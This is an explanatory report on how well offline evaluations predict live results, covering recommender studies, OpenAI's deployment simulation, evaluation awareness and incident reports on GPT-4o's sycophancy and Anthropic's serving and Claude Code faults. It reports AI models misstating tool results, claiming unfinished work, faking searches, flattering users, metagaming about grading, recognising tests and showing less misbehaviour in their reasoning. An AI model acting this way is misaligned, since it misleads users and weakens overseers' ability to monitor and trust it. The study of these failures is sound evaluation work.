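| 78 within a tier | Composite | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

The composite never predicted a rise where engagement significantly fell, or the reverse. It predicted 17 changes where the experiment found no significant change, and it missed 10 changes that the experiment found. Some of the 17 may have been real effects too small for the experiment to detect.

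Most of the composite's advantage comes from the tier term, which records whether the new version's model is in a higher capability tier than the control's, a lower one or the same one. Of the 90 contrasts just after the freeze, 22 were between tiers. The raw score predicted that engagement would rise in all 22, but engagement fell in every one. The composite predicted all 22 correctly. So did a version of the formula that used only the tier term, with the composite's margins of error, which means the classifier contributed nothing to those correct predictions.

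A team may already know which of two models is more capable, so predicting the direction in these cases is less of an achievement than the 97.1% figure makes it look. But the tier term isn't sufficient by itself. When Li and colleagues gave it margins of error based only on earlier data, it produced no calls in the same 90 contrasts. On 84 earlier contrasts, the tier term alone reached an F1 of 48.2%, the classifier alone 63.9%, the two together 77.7%, and the full formula 87.3%.

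The raw score's failure shows that a good overall success rate can hide a range in which a score fails. Before the freeze, the raw score had given 57 correct predictions and six in the wrong direction on contrasts between tiers. The later contrasts had much higher raw scores than most of the earlier ones. Only eight earlier contrasts had scores that high, and the raw score had predicted the wrong direction for six of them.

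Within a tier, the composite's lead over the raw score was only 3.7 points, and it ranged from 0 to 11.1 when the engineers resampled whole experiments. Of the 90 earlier contrasts, 68 were within a tier, and only one of those had a significant live change. The composite made 12 calls on those 68 contrasts, and none was correct. Across both later groups, 25 of its 54 calls within a tier were correct, or 46%.

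This weakness matters because the engineers mainly use the composite to choose between versions saved during training and between system prompts, and both choices usually involve models from the same tier. For these decisions, 66.7% is a better guide than 81.1%, and it remains uncertain how much the formula adds to the raw score, if anything.

Li and colleagues made all the predictions before any user saw the new versions, so they could not tune the predictions to the results. However, they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after the results were known, which can lead researchers to favour flattering measures without meaning to. The split by tier is unlikely to reflect this bias, because it exposes the main weakness of the composite, but a plan fixed in advance would have been more convincing.

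The 113 contrasts are also not all independent tests, because they come from eight experiments, one of which supplied 36, and contrasts in the same experiment can share a control group. When every experiment counts equally, the composite's F1 falls from 81.1% to 63.0%, and the raw score's falls to 16.0%. Across both later groups, 11 experiments had at least one significant live change, and the composite made no wrong-direction calls in them. By the calculation used earlier for rare failures, finding none in 11 independent experiments is compatible with wrong-direction calls in up to 24% of such experiments.

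Still, the composite did much better than the alternatives that Li and colleagues tested. On 157 contrasts, it reached an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of five other offline evaluators in use at the company reached 46.7%. One of the five made no correct calls. Teams that trust an offline evaluator without checking it against experiments could be relying on one that performs as poorly.

The study also does not establish whether the predicted outcome is desirable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a user may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it was not. They recommend using the composite to decide which versions to test first, and basing launch decisions on experiments and human review.

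### What recommender systems add

Recommender-system researchers have compared offline and live results for longer, and their findings vary widely. *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) describes an early comparison on a Swiss news site. The methods that did best offline lost their lead in live use, apparently because they favoured already popular items.

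Live comparisons of many systems are expensive, so Krauth and colleagues tested 11 recommenders on simulated users in six artificial environments. They scored each recommender on a fixed dataset, then had it make recommendations to the simulated users, whose ratings served as the "online" result. Better offline scores generally went with higher ratings, but beyond a certain point ratings improved little with further offline gains.

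The simulation also produced an exception. A recommender that simply suggested popular items scored about as badly offline as random choice, but it did much better than random choice in one environment, where simulated users came to like topics they saw often. This advantage disappeared when the researchers kept users' tastes fixed. An offline dataset cannot capture such an effect, because the recommender has not yet influenced anyone. The simulation does not show whether real users behave the same way.

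Later studies with real users suggest that an offline score predicts best when it measures almost the same thing as the live outcome. Wang and colleagues at Amazon compared 114 pairs of product-ranking models by interleaving, with units sold as the live outcome, and then checked 36 offline measures against the results. The best measures, which rewarded models for ranking purchased products highly, matched the live result in 97% of the 101 pairs with a significant live difference.

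Other measures used an estimated probability of purchase, calculated by dividing purchases by the number of times customers had seen the product and correcting for its position on the page. These measures agreed with the live result at most 78% of the time, but they were slightly better at finding statistically significant differences between models offline. A measure can therefore distinguish models reliably and still be worse at predicting which one will sell more.

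Wilm and Normann, working with the German online shop OTTO, show that an offline gain can predict an improvement on one live measure and a decline on another. They trained one recommender with an adjustable setting that gives more weight either to clicks or to orders. For two weeks in 2024, they randomly assigned users to five groups, each with a different setting, and recorded about 26.5 million impressions.

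The main offline measure, Recall@20, is the share of test cases in which the top 20 recommendations include the item the user clicked next. A 1% increase in Recall@20 was associated with a 0.9% higher click-through rate but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. Total units sold still rose, so the change would count as an improvement if judged by sales but not if judged only by purchases per click.

The experiment supports conclusions about that setting on that site. The analysis uses millions of impressions but only five different offline scores, all from the same model, so it can't establish that Recall@20 would predict the effect of switching to a different model.

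The relationship between offline scores and live results can also differ between users. Peska scored 800 variants of a recommender for a Czech travel agency offline and tested 12 of them live. Variants with better ranking scores tended to get more clicks from visitors who had viewed few tours, but fewer from visitors who had viewed at least 16, perhaps because those visitors had already seen the obvious choices. Peska then used the results to pick new variants that were expected to do well. They got slightly more clicks than the previous best, but the difference was not significant. The patterns for individual groups of users are also uncertain, because the first live test produced only 928 clicks across all 12 variants.

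Kasalický and colleagues report the least encouraging result. They deployed five models on each of five commercial services, including a pet shop and a video streaming site, and checked how often the model with the best offline score also had the highest click-through rate. With a standard version of recall as the offline score, this happened 12.86% of the time, below the 20% expected from choosing at random. With a version that gave less credit for popular items and tested only on later behaviour, it happened 34.29% of the time.

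Both percentages rest on very little evidence. They match 9 and 24 successes out of 70, which is how many choices there would be if five services were each tested with 14 lengths of recommendation list. Different list lengths on the same service are not independent tests. The researchers also used the same data to select the better version from 42 candidates, so its advantage would probably shrink on new services.

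The contrast with Amazon's 97% is partly because picking the better of two clearly different models is easier than picking the best of five similar ones. Amazon also used offline measures based on purchases to predict purchases, and its engineers replayed queries soon after customers made them.

### Screening hides the failures of a score

Companies that build AI agents increasingly use offline tests to decide which versions to test in live experiments. Nubank's engineers ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of freely available models. In a live A/B test, the model they chose raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human help by 8.82 percentage points. Customer satisfaction did not change significantly. The screening evidently worked as an inexpensive way to find a good candidate.

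It is harder to tell whether the scores predict live results. Alcobaça and colleagues report a high correlation between simulated and live scores for four versions of an earlier agent. But model judges produced both sets of scores, one from simulated conversations and the other from real ones. The comparison shows that the agent behaves similarly with simulated and real customers, not that versions with higher scores satisfy customers more. With only four versions, two unrelated rankings would also have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

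Gupta and colleagues go further and write that development guided by offline evaluation "reliably predicts production impact". They report A/B tests of five agents, all of which improved customer satisfaction. But they run live tests only on versions that do well offline. Customers never used the rejected versions, so the five successes show that the versions which passed were good but can't show that the rejected ones were worse.

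The food-delivery company Meituan has a similar rule. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the company's customer-service model must at least equal the deployed version offline before it is compared live with GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace. Over five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed failures in offline tests fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Live satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 0.3 and then 1.7 points above it, which Jiang and colleagues describe as comparable. Offline and live results improved together. However, Meituan's model ended with fewer than half as many offline failures as GPT-5.4 but only roughly equal live satisfaction.

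### When an offline score has earned use as a predictor

A team needs a fairly long record of past changes that pairs each offline prediction, written down before the experiment, with a live result from random assignment. If the meeting team's benchmark had picked the right direction in eight out of eight past launches, its true success rate could still be as low as 69%, using a 95% lower bound.

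A record that mixes different kinds of change can mislead. In an example Schultzberg constructs with two kinds of change, the offline effect does not predict the live effect within either kind. But one kind has higher averages on both, so in the combined data the offline effect appears to explain 81% of the variation in the live effect. Meta's results show why this matters in practice, since a single F1 of 81.1% combines very accurate predictions between tiers with mediocre ones within them. A team should measure how well offline effects predict live ones separately for changes of model, prompt and search method, and should choose these groups before looking at the results.

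Noise can make a useful offline score look useless, because the offline and live effects are both estimates, and random errors in each weaken the measured relationship between them. In Schultzberg's main illustration, the true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the true live effects, but the measured offline effects explain only 24% of the variation in the measured live effects. Teams know roughly how noisy their measurements are, so they can correct for this noise and estimate the true relationship.

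A biased judge is a more serious problem, because adding test cases does not remove the bias and can make a team more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose version B produces good answers two percentage points more often than version A. If the judge accepts 90% of A's good answers but only 87% of B's, and rejects 95% of bad answers from either, B can score 0.25 percentage points lower than A.

A team with a suitable record can set thresholds for action. In the same illustration, the team can release a change without an A/B test if its offline gain is at least 2.94 points, because the chance that it fails to help users is then at most 10%. The team drops a change that scores 3.02 points or more below the current version and runs an A/B test on everything in between. Even under these favourable assumptions, about 80% of changes would need an A/B test.

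The thresholds also depend on how many past experiments the team has run. Schultzberg simulated a stricter rule that allowed at most 5% of released changes to be mistakes. The share of mistakes exceeded that limit in 20% of simulations when the thresholds were based on 100 past experiments, and in 6% when they were based on 400. Few product teams have run 400 comparable experiments. The simulations also assume that the statistical model is correct.

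If offline scores had no useful relationship to live outcomes in past experiments, the same method leads to testing every change live. Schultzberg applied it to 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A model judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and these ratings were compared with the share of readers who clicked. After correction for noise, the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. To qualify for release without a test, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The judge may still have measured clarity well, since clear headlines don't necessarily attract more clicks.

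On present evidence, a team can reasonably use an offline score to choose what to test once the score has beaten simple alternatives on comparable past experiments. Meta's composite meets that standard for comparisons between tiers, and Amazon's best measures meet it for product rankings. If the score is wrong, the team wastes an experiment or misses an improvement. Releasing a change without an experiment requires much stronger evidence, because a bad change would reach every user. None of these studies shows that an AI assistant's offline score is good enough for that.

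A team that releases changes based on offline scores alone will stop learning whether the scores still work, because it no longer measures the live effect of those changes. Schultzberg therefore recommends A/B testing a random share of them, along with some that the score would reject.

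## Forecasting live failure rates by replaying past conversations

Predicting clicks, sales or engagement offline requires predicting how users will react. It may be easier to predict how often a new version will fail, because a model judge can check its replies for failures without data on users' reactions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real conversations, with an unreleased model writing the replies, to forecast how common each kind of failure will be after release.

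### From old conversations to a forecast

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers fix the instructions of a model judge for each kind of failure. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
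5. After the release, they run the same judges on the new model's live conversations and compare the rates.

The first four steps are an offline evaluation, because the cases are fixed and no user sees the replies. But unlike the cases in most benchmarks, these are a random sample of live use, so the failure rate can be used to estimate how common failures are in deployment.

The meeting team could do the same by running version B on a random sample of May's meetings and counting the summaries that invent a decision. If the team forecast 20 such summaries per 100,000 and the same judge found 60 per 100,000 in June, the forecast would be too low by a factor of three. A coverage score of 80% on 100 chosen transcripts can't be wrong in this way, because it doesn't predict a live figure.

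The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses whatever would have happened next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### The test on four ChatGPT models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it has not done.

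The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. The forecasts may not hold for the excluded traffic, which includes much business use.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of difficult prompts from live use that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the content categories. The other assumes that each type of failure will be as common as it was with the previous model.

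### Predicting the direction of a change

The simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Nine content categories over three releases give 27 comparisons between one model and the next. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it correctly in 7.

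Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the results gave no direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation was still more accurate, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 for the difficult prompts. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is little better than chance.

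Before a release, a developer can see only which rates the simulation forecasts will change a lot, not which ones actually will. In the published figures, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the actual rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those 12. A large forecast change in these categories therefore deserves attention.

### Predicting the rate itself

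The forecasts also seem to predict the rates themselves well. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

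The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are about a hundred times as common as others and tend to remain so across models. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous rates, meaning that they had put it on public record before seeing the results. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live data. If a forecast gives the failure rate as p, and the judge then flags K of N live replies, the loss is

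loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

The simulation had a lower (better) loss than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The hypothesis test gave a p-value of 0.66, so there is no evidence of an overall gain.

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
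| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate, correctly predicting that the rate would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low and wrongly suggested that the problem was disappearing, whereas reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have given a forecast about three times too low. Even without this category, the simulation's average loss would have been slightly higher than the loss from reusing the previous rates.

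The researchers point out that the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, although in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. But using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it will naturally do badly in categories picked because they changed. OpenAI's summary compares the two forecasts only for the categories with large changes and leaves out the overall result.

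### Did the environment change, or did the users?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because users bring different requests to the new model. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by taking users' live conversations with GPT-5.4 and replaying them with the same model.

Suppose the original forecast was 10 failures per 100,000, this second replay gives 15, and the live rate is 30. The two replays use the same model and environment, so the rise from 10 to 15 comes from the change in conversations. The second replay and live use share the same model and conversations, so the rise from 15 to 30 comes from the environment. The two factors multiply to give the total error:

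1.5 × 2 = 3

The two errors can also cancel. If the live rate had been 10, the original forecast would have matched it exactly, even though both parts were off by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this.

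This is encouraging, because engineers can correct software more easily than they can anticipate what users will ask. But the result comes from one release, and the researchers caution that a model with very different abilities or tools could change users' requests much more. Failure rates also varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they differed between models. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, although changes to the system prompt could explain some of the variation.

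### Which forecasts came before the release

The main GPT-5.4 forecasts were made after the model's release, although the paper's title refers to predictions "before release". Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered the main forecasts on 20 April. These forecasts were blinded, because nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day.

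Williams and colleagues found two mistakes after seeing the results. One had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were. The other was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's live rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which favoured the simulation. Their appendix shows how the results changed.

| Forecasts | Better than previous rates? | Better than difficult prompts? |
|---|---|---|
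| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, blinded | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are better evidence about the improved method because the team could not have tuned them to results it had not seen. The corrected advantage over difficult prompts is only suggestive, and the researchers say it should not count as confirmation.

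Checking a forecast also requires the measuring procedure to stay the same. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company could not check them fairly because the simulation had since changed significantly.

### Failures that the comparison cannot reveal

The same judges score the simulated and live replies, so comparing the two failure rates can't reveal an error that affects both equally. If the true failure rate is 40 per 100,000 and the judges miss half of the failures, both the forecast and the live figure will be 20 per 100,000. Their agreement would show that the simulation resembles live use, but not that the judges' counts are correct.

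The judges for deception also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If that reasoning did not reveal that the model was deceiving the user, the judge might miss the deception both before and after release. This concern is growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain evidence of misbehaviour.

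Like any benchmark, the simulation can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

If nobody has thought of a type of failure, the audit also has to notice it. The team assumed in its preregistration that the audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new types in about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations, where a failure with a prevalence of 0.003% should appear about 20 times. The evidence for the assumption is thin. The researchers found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but this is one retrospective case of a fairly common failure.

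### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also looked for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how the model's behaviour might be graded, rewarded or monitored.

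| Source of the conversations | Labelled as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unwanted goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
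| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The simulated conversations closely resemble live ones, as expected, since they begin with the same user messages. The traditional tests are easy to recognise, often from signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some live conversations also look like tests because users are trying out the model or doing homework.

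A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point. It also cites a study in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. The near-100% figures are therefore evidence that traditional tests look artificial, but they do not show that the results are wrong.

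A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this warning in a similar comparison for another developer's model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models studied.

Replaying the work of coding agents is harder, because each step may depend on files, networks and the results of earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict, so they had another language model imitate the tools' responses. To test the realism, they showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from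 guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

Even if simulations score high on realism in that test, later models may still recognize that they are being evaluated. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. The judge chose Astra's simulated continuation as the real one 42.6% of the time.

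Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had shown awareness of being tested. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it had recognised the test, but it cannot rule out awareness that did not appear in the models' reasoning.

Some evaluation awareness may be unavoidable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many dangerous situations arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in live use. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. Replaying old conversations cannot solve this problem, because it only reproduces situations that users have already brought to a model.

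### Can outsiders do this with public data?

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in private live data.

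The public WildChat data gave useful but rough estimates of live failure rates. Their correlation with the live rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

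WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and few involve the tools that newer models use. In the six categories closest to agents' work, such as misstating tool results, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

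Outsiders may not be able to match even these results, because Sheahan and Carroll ran the replays through the same safety systems as the live product. An outsider would probably have to use the API, which Wang and colleagues found can behave differently from the chat product.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models tested with both methods, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations (rank correlation 0.97). However, an OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies and may have favoured other OpenAI models. The comparison also had no live failure rates from the other companies, so it cannot show how accurate the method is for their products.

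## Incident reports on failures that passed offline tests

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts because they knew which failures to count. Companies sometimes miss a failure because none of their tests measures it, or because the tests run in the wrong place. Occasionally they publish an incident report explaining how the fault reached users, and three of these reports, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, describe the tests in enough detail to compare them.

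### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. One added a reward signal (a score that the model is trained to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

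The offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good". No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged it.

The new version also did well in a small A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A larger test would only have measured that preference more precisely.

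The A/B test was also not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI judged versions partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just trained the model to raise. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a more flattering model, which then looks like an improvement in the A/B test.

The only warning before release came from people who talked to the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive reactions and later called that the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

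Users complained immediately after the release. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. The A/B test may still have been right about what most users liked, since the complaints came from the most vocal users and the majority may well have enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' enjoyment as sufficient evidence of quality.

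Withdrawing the update did not solve the problem either, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. An A/B test against that version could measure only how much more flattering the April update was.

OpenAI has since measured sycophancy both offline and live. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the offline score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The offline and live results agree well, but OpenAI had also trained gpt-5-main to lower a sycophancy score. If the same grader was used in training and in both tests, all these figures would miss any flattery it fails to recognise.

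### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025. Anthropic had not changed the models. The faults were in the software that runs them on its servers.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across servers made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

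Two other faults appeared in late August. A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or introduced obvious syntax errors into code. New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a release to a small group. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, it can still pass a programming task if it corrects its own syntax error.

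Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not connect the increase with that day's routine change. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

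Persistent complaints eventually led Anthropic to investigate in late August, and it began releasing a fix for the routing fault on 4 September.

The routing fault affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for its first 24 days and peaked at 16% four days before the fix. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which proposes a way for outsiders to notice changes in a served model, makes the delay sound worse than it was by describing the faults as undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of requests at peak.

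### How an average hides a serious fault

Anthropic does not report how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose that the wrong servers lowered the success rate on a benchmark by 20 percentage points. If the benchmark's requests went through the live system and met the fault as often as users' requests did, the average would fall by

0.8% × 20 points = 0.16 points

In the worst hour, it would have fallen by 16% × 20 = 3.2 points.

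To see how many test cases it takes to detect such a drop, a team can use a method from Amazon. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply a form of the sign test to the old and new systems' results on the same cases. From their formula for statistical power, the number of cases needed is about

n ≈ 6.18 × f ÷ d²

where d is the drop in the success rate and f is the share of cases on which the two systems' results differ. The constant assumes 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

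Even two runs of a healthy system can give different outputs. Suppose two healthy runs differ on 10% of cases, and a healthy server and a faulty one differ on 30%.

| Share of test requests that reach the wrong servers | Drop in the average | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 245,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 800 |
| 100% | 20 points | about 46 |

Few benchmarks have 245,000 cases, but 46 would be enough to detect the failure if engineers ran them separately on each type of server, using the kind of requests that type actually receives. A benchmark run only on correctly configured machines would find nothing, however many cases it had. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and that it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken implementations.

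A fault in 0.8% of requests can also affect many more than 0.8% of users. If the system routes each message independently, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance that at least one goes to the wrong server (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). During the incident, about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message.

Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so the routing was not independent from one request to the next. Some users had long runs of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

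### Claude Code's settings, memory and instructions

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In use | Evidence before release | What led to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks | Users said they preferred stronger results |
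| Old reasoning cleared after a long pause | 26 March to 10 April | The code passed human and automated checks | User reports and more than a week of investigation |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests without a decline | A broader set of evaluations |

The tests did detect that lowering the default effort reduced quality. Anthropic considered a small loss worth the shorter wait, but many users disagreed. Before the company published its report, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, still called the new setting a "sweet spot" for most users. A benchmark can measure quality and waiting time, but it can't establish which one users care about more.

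The second change was meant to save computing costs by having Claude Code clear its older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after an hour away. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so it kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. A test that runs a task without an hour's pause would never trigger the bug. Anthropic's staff use the tool, but two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

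With the length limits, Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in a final answer. Before release, Anthropic's evaluations showed no decline. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits.

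That result is suggestive, but the report does not give the number of evaluations, their size or a margin of error. If there were 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes a false alarm less likely. Removing one instruction has little downside, so Anthropic could reasonably act without stronger proof. If the 3% means three percentage points, and results differ on 10% of cases as assumed earlier, a 500-task benchmark would miss a real drop of that size about one time in three.

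Live signals were again hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so outsiders running a benchmark through it would have seen no decline.

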